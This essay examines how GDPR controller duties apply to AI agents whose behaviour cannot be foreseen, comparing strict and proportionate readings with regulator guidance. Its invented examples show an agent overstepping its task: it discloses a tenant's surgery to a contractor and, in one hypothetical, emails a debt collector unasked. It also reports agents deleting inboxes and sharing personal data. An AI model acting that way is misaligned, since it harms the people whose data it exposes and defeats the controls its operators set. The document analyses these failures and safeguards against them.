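# Data protection duties of control and AI systems whose behaviour cannot be foreseen

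## What the law asks of a controller, and why learned systems are hard to foresee

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people, and it places most of the duties on whoever decides why and how to use that information. In an invented example, a housing association gives an AI system access to its email and tenant files and asks it to book a boiler repair for a tenant. The system asks the contractor for an early date and adds that the tenant is recovering from cancer surgery. It found this detail in an old complaint, and nobody at the association meant to pass it on.

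The association chose the software, connected it to the files and typed the request, but nobody there chose the sentence about the surgery or could have predicted it. Views differ on how much that should count. On the strict view, an organisation is responsible for what a system does with personal data even if it could not foresee the result. On the proportionate view, the law requires care matched to the risk, so an organisation can have done enough and still see something go wrong. On the mismatch view, the duties presuppose knowledge and control that nobody running such a system has. All three are readings of the same text, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which the UK keeps in its own version.

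### Controllers, processors and data subjects

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Processing covers nearly everything done with such data, including storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing them. The tenant is therefore a data subject, and the system processed her data at least twice, when it consulted the complaint and when it sent the email. Because the detail concerned her health, it also belongs to the special categories of data that Article 9 protects more strictly.

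The controller is the person or body that decides the purposes and means of the processing (why and how it is done). Here the association is the controller, even if none of its staff ever opened the file. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, as the company hosting the association's email might. Two bodies that decide the purposes and means together are joint controllers. A contract can indicate who holds which role but does not decide it. *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), instead bases the roles on who has "genuine, real-life influence and control" over the processing.

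The AI system itself holds none of these roles. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes AI agents as means of processing, like any other tool a controller selects. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out through tools such as email, databases or a browser. The AEPD gives the example of an employee's business trip. The analysis of purpose, necessity and legal basis starts out the same whether an office assistant, an outside travel agency or an AI agent books the trip, and the agent's peculiarities are considered only afterwards. The boiler email therefore raises the same first questions as it would if a clerk had written it.

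### Duties worded as results

Article 5(1) of the GDPR sets out the principles that all processing must satisfy. Three of them matter most in disputes about AI.

Purpose limitation means that a controller collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and does not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The association holds the complaint in order to deal with it. Hurrying a contractor is a different purpose. Under Article 6(4), the association must judge whether that purpose is compatible by considering the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Most of these factors would count against mentioning the surgery.

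Data minimisation means that the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A contractor needs an address, a phone number and a description of the fault.

Accuracy means that the data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date. If the surgery had been a neighbour's, the email would have breached this principle too. The requirement that data be accurate is unqualified, but the controller need only take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data.

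The remaining principles require processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, forbid keeping data in identifiable form for longer than necessary, and call for "appropriate security". The word "appropriate" makes the security duty a matter of degree. The others have no such qualifier, and none of the principles mentions what the controller knew or could have known.

Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with these principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* describes this as a further task of proving compliance at any time. With a learned system, proving compliance may be harder than complying. An association whose agent had so far sent only compliant emails might still struggle to show why the next one would comply too.

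Articles 28 and 29 govern those who process data on a controller's behalf. A controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate measures, and it must bind them by a contract under which they process data only on documented instructions. A processor that starts deciding purposes and means for itself becomes a controller for that processing. Article 29 forbids processors, and anyone working under the authority of a controller or processor, to process the data except on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires it. This is again a duty of result, so processing outside the instructions is a breach however careful everyone was. But the article applies to processors and persons, not to software, so it covers an AI agent at most indirectly, through whoever runs it. An instruction as loose as "book a repair" also leaves much room for argument about what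 it covered.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice has considered what counts as such a decision. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards are still required in all three cases, and in the contract and consent cases people must at least be able to get a human to intervene, state their own view and contest the outcome.

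### Duties worded as appropriate measures

Article 24 requires the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that its processing complies with the regulation and to be able to prove it. What is appropriate depends on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing and on the likelihood and severity of the risks. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires measures that put the data protection principles into effect, both when the controller decides how to process the data and during the processing itself. By default, the system should process only the data needed for each specific purpose. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing of whether the measures work, and it binds processors as well as controllers.

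Articles 25 and 32 also let the controller take into account the state of the art and the cost of implementation, but Article 24 mentions neither. Because Article 24 is the general provision, this omission makes it harder to read the whole regulation as a duty of reasonable effort. However, the drafters could evidently write either a strict duty or a duty of effort, since Article 29 forbids processing outside instructions, while Article 32(4) requires the controller only to "take steps to ensure" that people under its authority keep to them.

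Under a duty to take appropriate measures, something can go badly wrong without a breach of the law, as a ruling of December 2023 shows. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, recounts that in July 2019 the media reported an intrusion into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, after which data about millions of people appeared on the internet. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *EU Court of Justice Confirms GDPR Security Measures Can Be “Appropriate”* (2023), the leak was not in itself an infringement, and the agency would be liable only if it had failed to put appropriate security in place. However, the ruling concerned security against outsiders, whereas the boiler email went out through the association's own tool, during a task the association had set. The principles of purpose limitation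 and minimisation also do not contain the word "appropriate".

Under Article 35, a controller must assess the impact of the "envisaged processing operations" before starting any type of processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people, in particular because it uses new technologies. An assessment is always required in some cases, including large-scale processing of health data and systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. Because the assessment is made in advance, it can only cover what somebody is able to envisage.

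The two kinds of wording can be read together in two ways. On one reading, Article 5 fixes what the controller must achieve, and Articles 24, 25 and 32 only require it to organise itself accordingly. On the other, the later articles define what complying with Article 5 amounts to in practice. Article 24 requires appropriate measures "to ensure" compliance, where "ensure" supports the first reading and "appropriate" the second. Riccio (2024), a comparative lawyer writing on accountability and liability under the GDPR, emphasises that data protection authorities, national courts and the EU's Court of Justice have interpreted these rules differently.

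The GDPR's wording may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in the Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, and the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected a narrower definition of personal data but accepted new provisions on using data to train AI. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing wording still applied.

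### How a learned system produces its outputs

Ordinary software does what its programmers wrote. In a conventional repair-booking program, a programmer would have written a rule such as "send the contractor the tenant's name, address and phone number", and anyone who can read code could check beforehand that no health information would go out. Such programs have bugs, some of them serious, but a programmer can find and change the lines that cause them.

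A learned system has no such lines. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (a large language model has billions). They then run a procedure that repeatedly compares the system's predictions with a large set of examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The resulting parameters work, but none of them stands for "things not to tell contractors", and with present methods an operator cannot tell from inspecting them how the system will treat a complaint file that was not among the examples.

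Chance also affects the output. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then assigns token i a probability of exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after the words "the tenant is" the token "available" has a probability of 0.97 and "recovering" a probability of 0.01. On average, one run in a hundred will continue with "recovering" and may go on to mention the surgery, and the association could not learn of this possibility from the other ninety-nine.

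An operator can remove most of this randomness by setting T close to zero. The software then takes the highest-scoring token nearly every time, and the same request tends to give the same answer. But the operator still cannot foresee that answer without running the system, and a small change in the wording of the request or in the files may produce a different one.

The ICO notes that large language models often show "emergent" behaviour, which their developers did not plan during training, and that even the developers may be unable to guarantee to the organisations using their models how the models will behave. Those organisations are unlikely to control the original training data, and so are unlikely to control the model's core behaviour. The ICO made these points in a consultation, not in settled guidance, though they follow fairly directly from how developers build and distribute the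 models.

Agents are even harder to foresee. The AEPD describes an agent as breaking a task into subtasks and working through them in a chain, which can be very long, with different tools and services at different stages. The output of each step becomes input to the next. If each step goes as intended with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, a 50-step task goes entirely as intended with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, and a 100-step task with probability about 37 per cent. Real steps are not independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or an early misreading (taking the complaint for part of the repair request, say) may make every later step worse. Either way, small differences near the start can lead to quite different results.

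People can still influence behaviour they cannot foresee. The AEPD attributes what an agent does to the developers who design and tune it, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its goals and decides which tools it can use. By connecting the complaint files, the association made the boiler email possible, even if it could not have predicted the email from that decision.

### Retention, output and action

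"Unpredictable" can refer to three separate things about a learned system, and they do not engage the same duties.

Retention concerns what a trained model keeps of its training data. Developers want the parameters to capture general patterns, but the model also stores some passages so closely that a user can extract them, which is known as memorisation. The ICO lists the leaking of training data to a deployer's customers among the risks that deployers may inherit from the developer. The principles most obviously at stake are data minimisation and storage limitation. What the model has retained is fixed once training ends, often before the deployer has heard of the model.

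Output is the text, score or image that the system produces. It can contain private facts or false statements about a real person. A model can produce a false statement without having memorised it, because it generates plausible text whether or not the text is correct. This makes the accuracy principle hard to satisfy. Unlike retention, output can differ with each run.

Action is what the system does through its tools, such as sending, deleting, buying or looking things up. In the case of the boiler email, the model had retained nothing about the tenant and took the details from files the association had given it access to. Purpose limitation, instructions and security all apply to actions, and a disclosure by email cannot be undone once the recipient has read it. The AEPD points out that each call an agent makes to an outside service is in effect a partial output, which may contain personal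 data and which the user and the controller might never see.

### Three degrees of foreseeability

It also matters what people could not foresee. They may be unable to foresee the exact event, such as an agent sending a particular sentence about a particular tenant to a particular contractor. They may be unable to foresee even the type of event, such as an agent with access to case files passing on more than the recipient needs. Or they may have no reason to think that anything will go wrong.

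The operator of a learned system nearly always knows that something will go wrong, but not exactly what. Suppose a chatbot discloses someone's private details in one answer out of a million and gives two million answers a week. The operator cannot predict which answers will do this, but can expect an average of two a week. The chance of four weeks without a disclosure is about e⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000.

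Most of the argument is therefore about types of event. The risk-based articles of the GDPR appear to work at this level, because likelihood and severity are properties of kinds of event, and Article 35 refers to a type of processing. They do not require a controller to have predicted the particular email. The boiler email belongs to a type that was foreseeable by February 2026 at the latest, when the AEPD described it in a published guide. The AEPD warned that an agent with too much freedom to call tools that gather internal information may send out data irrelevant to the task.

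Whether an incident was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes its type. Any organisation with an email account can foresee that "personal data reach the wrong person", so this broad description does little to distinguish careful controllers from careless ones. Almost nobody would have foreseen the narrower "the agent cites a tenant's illness to get an earlier appointment". A controller arguing that it could not have known will favour the narrow description and a complainant the broad one, and the words "likelihood and severity" do not settle which to use.

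The hardest cases are those where the association knows only that the agent might fail, because the failure would be of a kind nobody has seen before. It cannot target a safeguard at a failure it cannot describe, but it can still keep complaint files out of the agent's reach, have a member of staff approve each outgoing email, or book its boiler repairs by telephone. The strict and proportionate views disagree on whether the GDPR can oblige it to book repairs by telephone.

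## The view that unpredictability is no excuse

Holders of the strict view would answer that the housing association did not have to use an AI agent. In their view, if it cannot show that the agent will handle tenants' data lawfully, the GDPR requires it to restrict the agent until it can, or to book boiler repairs another way, such as by telephone. Regulators in Spain, the Netherlands and the UK have each published parts of this argument, with reservations of their own.

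### The argument from the choice to deploy

The argument has five steps:

1. A body is a controller because it decides the purposes and means of processing.
2. An AI agent is a means of processing, as a database or a hired service is.
3. A body that decides to use an agent has therefore made the kind of decision to which the GDPR attaches responsibility. It need not also have decided on each email or search that follows.
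4. Under Article 5(2), a controller must be able to demonstrate that its processing complies with the data protection principles.
5. A controller that cannot demonstrate this for an agent may not use the agent for that processing.

None of these steps involves foreseeability. In the boiler case, the relevant decision is to connect the complaint files and let the agent send email unsupervised.

Much of the material for this argument comes from the AEPD's 2026 guide, which lists regulatory compliance first among the obligations of a controller that uses agents. The AEPD says that a controller has intervened in an agent's design "at least by the fact of choosing" such a system. It also treats the level of autonomy as the controller's design decision, with four settings: the agent proposes and a person operates, the two collaborate, the agent operates and a person is consulted or approves, or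 the agent operates while a person observes. An association that chose the last setting would therefore have little basis for using the agent's independence as an excuse.

### The office assistant and the travel agency

The AEPD uses its example of a business trip to get past what it calls the "technological fog" around agents. The agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks the exchange rate and the state of transport routes, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant arranging the trip would use the same data and services. A travel agency hired to arrange it would be a processor, and in the AEPD's view the agency should offer the same guarantees whether people or an agent do the work.

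In another of the guide's examples, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It can download the whole list, which means processing data about every other guest, or it can ask the organiser about one name. The AEPD points out that the example does not specify whether a person or an agent does the checking. In both cases, minimisation depends on how the task is designed and what instructions are given.

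A controller cannot escape a duty by replacing a clerk with software. But clerks are unpredictable too, and the association may employ one without proving that she will never mention a tenant's illness to a contractor. It has to instruct her properly, supervise her and limit what she can see. If the same analysis applies to an AI agent, the same standard presumably should too, which is close to the proportionate view.

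A defender of the strict view can reply that a clerk comes with safeguards that an agent lacks. Article 29 binds her personally, she can lose her job, and she has spent a lifetime learning what people regard as private. An agent may also repeat one flaw across thousands of repairs before anyone notices. These differences increase the risk, which is a good reason to demand greater care from a controller that uses an agent, but they do not turn a duty of care into a duty of result.

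### Deploying without full control

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts that developers and deployers "don't have full control over the behaviour of those systems". They still control whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO expects that some organisations may try to blame an agent for errors, but says that an agent is not a legal entity and that the organisation remains responsible.

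The ICO applies this view to unforeseen uses of data, which are the hardest cases for the other two views. It warns that future agents may repurpose information, or seek out new information without the person's knowledge, in ways their developers did not anticipate. Transparency obligations nevertheless "remain the same", and the controller must work out how to meet them before processing begins. The organisation should also assess beforehand whether the agent could infer or use special category data, such as details of the tenant's surgery. If it could, the organisation needs a legal ground for that use, or it can restrict the agent by technical means.

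The ICO's report has limited authority. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is expressly not "guidance", and the ICO calls its contents "early thoughts". The duties it describes are binding because they come from the UK GDPR, but a court could reject the ICO's argument that an organisation is responsible for what a system does because it could have chosen not to deploy it.

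MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) summarises the Dutch data protection authority's February statement on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can access emails, files and online accounts without prior approval. The authority called it a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies to avoid such tools on sensitive systems. Its concern was cybersecurity, so the warning was mainly about abuse by outsiders and less about unexpected behaviour by the agent itself.

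According to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (April 2026), an IT security company had spotted a dozen potentially dangerous actions by AI agents, from deleting an email inbox to sharing personal information. Each published warning makes it harder for the next deployer to claim that it did not know this type of event could happen, even if it could not foresee the specific incident.

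### Technical impossibility

A controller might argue that compliance is technically impossible. In a May 2024 report, the ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, wrote that controllers cannot invoke technical impossibility to justify non-compliance with the GDPR. It pointed to Article 25, whose duties begin when the controller chooses how to process personal data. On this reasoning, a company that builds or buys a system unable to correct a false statement about someone has caused its own inability to comply.

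Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's position that controllers should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects, and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stays responsible for personal data that users type in. Although OpenAI could not predict what any one user would enter, it could be sure that some would enter personal data. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, by the law firm William Fry, adds that warning users about unreliable answers does not satisfy the accuracy principle. It also notes that the taskforce's report gives only "preliminary views", issued while national investigations were still running.

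The remedies the taskforce suggested were milder than its language. They included telling users that the output is probabilistic and may be made up. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes the suggestions as "rather more timid" than US remedies, since the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in several cases of consumer harm. The paper also says that several GDPR duties may prove impossible or too costly for OpenAI to meet. If so, the taskforce's sentence, taken literally, would make the service unlawful, and a disclaimer would be an odd remedy for that.

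The GDPR also makes some allowance for impossibility. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft adopted in July, confirm that a developer who collects training data from the web may not have to inform each person individually if doing so "proves impossible" or would take disproportionate effort. This exception comes from Article 14(5), and Article 19 has a similar one for telling recipients that data have been corrected or erased. Both sides can use these provisions, which show that the drafters did not always insist on the impossible, but also that they knew how to write such an exception, and Article 5 does not contain one. On the text alone, the second inference seems stronger, though it leaves open what Article 5 demands.

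*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) separates whether the law applies from what its consequences should be, a distinction missing from the taskforce's sentence. It argues that the law still applies when its consequences are difficult to enforce in practice, because exempting a technology on that ground would defeat the GDPR's protective purpose. But it also recommends adapting those consequences and developing new technical ways to comply. Someone can therefore reject impossibility as an excuse and still think that the remedy should depend on what is feasible.

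### From choosing a tool to answering for each act

Suppose that the boiler agent, while looking up the tenant's address, finds that she owes rent and emails a debt collection firm. The association had decided only on repairs, and the definition of a controller depends on who decides the purposes as well as the means. If leaving the agent free to act on whatever it found counts as deciding on debt collection, then "decides" means little more than "causes".

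Software cannot be a controller, so if the association is not responsible for the debt email, perhaps nobody is, and any company could reduce its duties by giving its agents vaguer instructions. This is a strong policy reason to attribute the email to the association, but how broadly the law's wording can be read depends on court rulings about who counts as a controller.

Attributing an act to the association also does not establish that it broke the law. Bulgaria's revenue agency was the controller of the data that intruders took, yet its security could still have been appropriate. Someone who favours proportionate care can agree that an agent is a means of processing and that choosing it makes the association responsible. The dispute is then about what a controller must demonstrate under Article 5(2).

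The association cannot be required to prove that no future email will ever breach the principles, because a rule demanding that proof would also forbid it to use the clerk. If an agent wrongly discloses something in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance that n independent test runs are all free of wrongful disclosures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So 3,000 such runs would allow the association to state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000. No number of runs can show that the rate is zero. These results hold only if the test files resemble the real ones and the supplier does not change the model in the meantime.

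One version of the strict view avoids this difficulty. If the agent has no access to the complaint files and no other source of health information, the association can show, without predicting the agent's behaviour, that the agent will not disclose the surgery. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) draws a comparable distinction for rules about what language models may output. Within the formal models it studies, exact enforcement is possible in some cases, but a general assurance of perfect enforcement is not. The paper concludes that invoking this impossibility to abdicate responsibility is "a moral failure". It equally rejects "demands for the impossible", which a strict reading of the GDPR would also have to avoid.

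### Whether unpredictability is inherent to agents

The AEPD claims that non-repeatable behaviour, where the same input leads to different actions on different runs, is "not inherent to the nature" of agentic AI. It blames implementations without adequate control over the information sources, outside services, software versions, task schedule and memory. If this is correct, it considerably strengthens the strict view, because the unpredictability a controller offers as an excuse would be the result of its own poor engineering.

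Yet on the next page of the guide, the AEPD writes that unpredictable inference breaks many of the classic guarantees of responsibility and accountability that people assumed for traditionally controlled software, and that checks made in advance become fragile. The two passages are compatible if the second describes what happens when a controller does not do what the first requires. On that reading, the guarantees break because of the controller's choice, which strengthens the strict view. But this argument depends on whether adequate control is achievable, and the AEPD admits that the complexity of agents makes control harder to maintain.

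The claim largely holds for repeatability. Outputs vary partly because tokens are sampled at random, and a low temperature mostly removes that variation. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives a second cause. Many systems select documents at query time, which changes the effective input. An operator can prevent this by freezing the files, but it cannot fix the contractor's replies in advance, and an agent that reads incoming email takes part of its input from strangers. The AEPD's conditions suit a closed office procedure much better than the open-ended work people buy agents for.

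Repeatability is also not enough for a controller, since an agent could mention the surgery on every run. Elsewhere in the guide, the AEPD acknowledges that complex systems can show emergent behaviour that analysing their components separately would not reveal. *Governance-as-Code* makes a similar point about training, that an assessment made before deployment cannot list the risks of a capability nobody could foresee. Trend Micro, which sells security products in this area, contradicts the AEPD's emphasis by calling unintended actions and data leaks "inherent to agentic AI itself". Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, says, "We don't understand why they do what they do."

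The claim that better engineering would make agents predictable therefore fails, but the strict view does not depend on it. If a controller could have avoided the unpredictability, it should have done so. If the unpredictability was unavoidable, the controller knew this, or should have known, when it chose the agent. Neither case provides an excuse, but the second shows only that the controller knowingly took a risk, and the GDPR permits some risks. Defenders of the strict view must still explain why the GDPR forbids this one, and they can do so only if Article 5 imposes duties of result.

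### What the view requires in practice

Under the strict view, the association must settle most questions before the agent does anything. It has to define a narrow purpose and give the agent only the files needed for it. The ICO explicitly rejects access to data "just because it might be useful" later. For serious processing, the AEPD wants evidence beyond paperwork before deployment, such as tests and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported. It also tells controllers to consider whether using a given service is proportionate or whether they should look for an alternative.

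The choice to deploy also continues after the first day. According to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), the Spanish authority urged users in October not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review their memory and history. An association that followed this advice would periodically have to decide whether the agent should keep its access, each time knowing more about how it behaves. Leaving the complaint files connected after the first boiler email would be a new decision, and much harder to defend than the original one.

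Where none of this produces adequate proof, the association has to do without the agent. *Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether regulators should prohibit technology that cannot comply with the law as written or whether the law should adapt; the strict view favours prohibition. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but committed to the Irish Data Protection Commission not to do so. The training was planned, so unpredictability was not the issue, and the Commission did not tell the companies to stop offering agents that read email.

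The AEPD also warns that "irrational rejection" of agents can do as much harm as uncritical acceptance, and it lists accepting the possibility of failure among its governance measures. This suggests that it does not consider every failure a breach.

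## The view that the law asks for proportionate care

On the proportionate view, whether a failure is a breach depends on the care the controller took. A controller complies when it has taken the measures that the risk called for, even if its agent then mentions a tenant's surgery to a contractor.

### The wording on risk

Articles 24, 25 and 32 of the GDPR require measures appropriate to the likelihood and severity of the risks, and a controller that weighs likelihoods has to expect that some risks will materialise. Articles 25 and 32 also list cost as a factor, which would be irrelevant if controllers had to ensure that nothing ever went wrong.

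Other provisions support this reading. Under Article 35(7), an impact assessment must set out measures "to address the risks", which requires less than removing them. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts, so the drafters did not prohibit all high-risk processing. Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours to report a data breach and requires no report if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 33 is weaker evidence, since legislators often forbid something and also provide for what happens when people do it anyway. The EDPB also accepts some remaining risk in AI models, because it can treat a model as anonymous when the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, even if it is above zero.

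But "appropriate" is a demanding standard. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) tie it to effectiveness, treating a measure as appropriate only if it puts the data protection principles into effect. For "state of the art", the guidelines draw on a 1978 ruling of Germany's Constitutional Court, which placed the term between generally accepted technical rules and current scientific research. A controller must therefore keep up with the most effective technology on the market but need not wait for a safeguard that exists only in research papers. The standard also changes over time, so a filter that was adequate last year may be inadequate now.

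The guidelines list "unpredictable processing" among the characteristics a controller must take into account, alongside special category data and automated decisions. Under these articles, unpredictability is therefore a reason for more safeguards, even when a controller pleads it as a defence.

### Support from scholars and regulators

Ana Beduschi, a professor at Exeter, defends the GDPR as an "appropriate baseline" in a 2026 study described in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*. She regards agents as tools, not controllers, but notes that they may in practice shape how data is processed by choosing methods and the order of tasks. She proposes matching oversight to the agent's degree of autonomy. With a simple agent, a person can take part in each decision. As autonomy grows, she would move to continuous oversight of the whole system,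 with the power to adjust or stop it. She would have developers build in the safeguards, and deployers check that they are switched on, audit the outputs and report anomalies.

Beduschi's approach asks for care, but she does not claim that the GDPR is enough by itself, and she wants fundamental rights assessments alongside it. She also sees a possible gap between what the law requires and what is technically possible when someone asks to have data erased that have already influenced an agent's decisions.

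Regulators also expect more of controllers when the risk is higher. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Risk based approach* tells organisations to determine their risk profile from the complexity and scale of the processing and the sensitivity of the data. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, the Spanish guide makes controllers responsible for assessing whether the effects of an agent's processing are proportionate. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* reports that Turkey's authority, which applies its own statute, recommends balancing autonomy with human oversight. These documents show how regulators want controllers to organise their work, but none of them settles whether a controller that has done all of it can still infringe Article 5.

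### The comparison with staff

No employer can foresee everything its staff will do with personal data, and the GDPR accepts supervision instead. Under Article 32(4), a controller must "take steps to ensure" that people under its authority follow instructions. That provision covers only natural persons, so the comparison between staff and software is an argument about what the law should require.

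This is a good argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a clerk wrongly discloses something in 1 of every 1,000 repair emails and an agent in 1 of every 10,000, and that the association sends 20,000 such emails a year. The clerk will make about 20 wrongful disclosures and the agent about two. If the law excuses the errors of a well-supervised clerk but treats each of the agent's errors as a breach, a cautious association will keep the clerk. Ten times as many tenants will then have their details disclosed, although the law is meant to protect them.

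The argument works only if the agent is the safer of the two, which the association would have to show. Supervision also works differently. The law firm Bristows points out that an agent has not taken the yearly compliance course, although developers can teach it what the controls are. A clerk who has been reprimanded will probably remember it, but a model whose parameters are fixed will repeat the error until someone changes its instructions, its access or the model itself. An organisation that relies on the comparison must therefore train and supervise its agent in a way equivalent to how it treats its clerk, and much of that work is engineering. The Court of Justice has ruled on the separate question of whether an organisation must compensate people when an employee disobeys.

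### Twenty failures a day

Failure rates matter much more when a system is large. In another invented example, a company's chatbot wrongly discloses someone's private details in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and it holds 200,000 conversations a day. The expected number of failures is 200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20 a day, or 7,300 a year. If the failures are independent, the daily count will be between 12 and 29 on about 19 days in 20. The chance of a day with no failures is e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 485 million.

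The risk of disclosure is low in any one conversation. But even if each conversation put only its own user's details at risk, someone who used the chatbot daily for a year would face about a 3.6 per cent chance of having their details disclosed. Across the whole service, disclosure is practically certain every day. "Likelihood" in Articles 24, 25 and 32 could refer to one conversation or to the whole service, but the same articles also require the controller to consider the scope of the processing, which the European Data Protection Board explains as its size and range. That favours counting the risk across the whole service, which the company accepts by keeping the chatbot running.

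Whether a measure is "appropriate" therefore has to depend on what more the company could do and how bad the remaining failures are, as well as on how likely failure is. Twenty wrong opening times a day might be tolerable where twenty disclosed diagnoses would not. Suppose a filter costing €100,000 a year would stop nine in ten of the disclosures. It would prevent 6,570 a year, at about €15 each, and the company would struggle to justify doing without it. About two disclosures a day would remain, and the GDPR doesn't specify how many are acceptable.

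The same calculation can weigh against the filter for a small controller. If the housing association used the same software for 2,600 repairs a year, it could expect about one failure every four years, and the filter would cost more than €400,000 for each disclosure it prevented. On cost alone, the association could decline to buy it, leaving each tenant with ten times the risk per conversation that the large company's customers face. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, held that people should have "the same level of protection" whatever the size of the organisation. The association can usually meet that standard more cheaply by keeping the complaint files away from the software. But when no cheap substitute exists, the proportionate view means weaker protection for the tenants of small landlords.

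### What care consists of

Since nobody can predict the individual failure, taking care has to mean making failures rarer, limiting the damage each can do and catching them quickly. Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University and former adviser to the ICO, gives an example in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A user asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The agent sends the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service, finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes, and adds the label "endocrinology" to the mailbox to help sort messages later. Navaie argues that the GDPR's principles still work here, but that an impact assessment written before launch cannot control a service the agent picks halfway through a task. He wants software to enforce the rules while the agent runs.

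Navaie recommends testing agents on synthetic and unusual cases before launch to find out whether they collect too much data or drift from their purpose. Testing on a large sample can also show how often a system fails. If the chatbot fails in 100 of a million test conversations, the company can estimate the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, give or take about a fifth.

Limits on access matter more, because they work even against failures that no test revealed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports the AEPD's "rule of 2", a rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action affecting people. The boiler agent did combine them, since it could read incoming email, open complaint files and send messages unsupervised. However, the association could satisfy the rule by blocking incoming email, which would not make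 the message about the surgery any less likely. The rule is a useful minimum, but the limit that would have helped here was one on access to the complaint files.

A limit can also apply to the task. Under what Navaie calls a purpose lock, the software stores the agent's goal as a fixed object. If the agent proposes a step beyond that goal, such as sorting health documents when it was asked to book an appointment, the software blocks the step, asks for fresh consent or refers the decision to a person. Bristows similarly concludes from the law that controllers may have to bar an agent from doing things they have not assessed, because they must settle the legal basis, the information they give people and any impact assessment before processing begins.

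After launch, the operator has to keep watching, partly because an agent can look efficient and consistent although nobody properly understands its behaviour, which the AEPD calls the "illusion of reliability". Monitoring is of little use without a rule about when to stop. The company with 20 expected failures a day could decide to suspend the chatbot after any day with more than 40. Chance alone would trigger this rule about once a century, while a doubling of the failure rate would trigger it within two or three days. But the company can count only the failures that somebody detects. Staff who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day would find one failure about every ten days, so the company would also need automatic detection and an easy way for people to complain.

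Finally, the operator needs records. Navaie proposes a searchable trace of the agent's plan, each tool call, the kinds of data involved and where they went. *From Rights to Runtime* similarly recommends readable activity logs, memory controls and "proportional safeguards". With such a trace, the association could tell the tenant what happened to her data and show a regulator how it had tried to prevent it. The trace may contain the detail about her surgery, so it needs access limits and a deletion date too.

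### Whether care turns principles into best efforts

Defenders of the strict view object that requiring only proportionate care makes binding principles optional. They argue that if trying hard enough counts as compliance, the tenant's protection depends on the association's budget.

Some industry arguments invite this objection. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton & Williams, maintains in *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014) that risk management does not alter rights or obligations and only calibrates how organisations meet them. Yet the paper also calls risk management "fundamentally a balancing test". If the association may balance the tenant's privacy against a quicker repair, it is hard to see how her rights remain unaltered.

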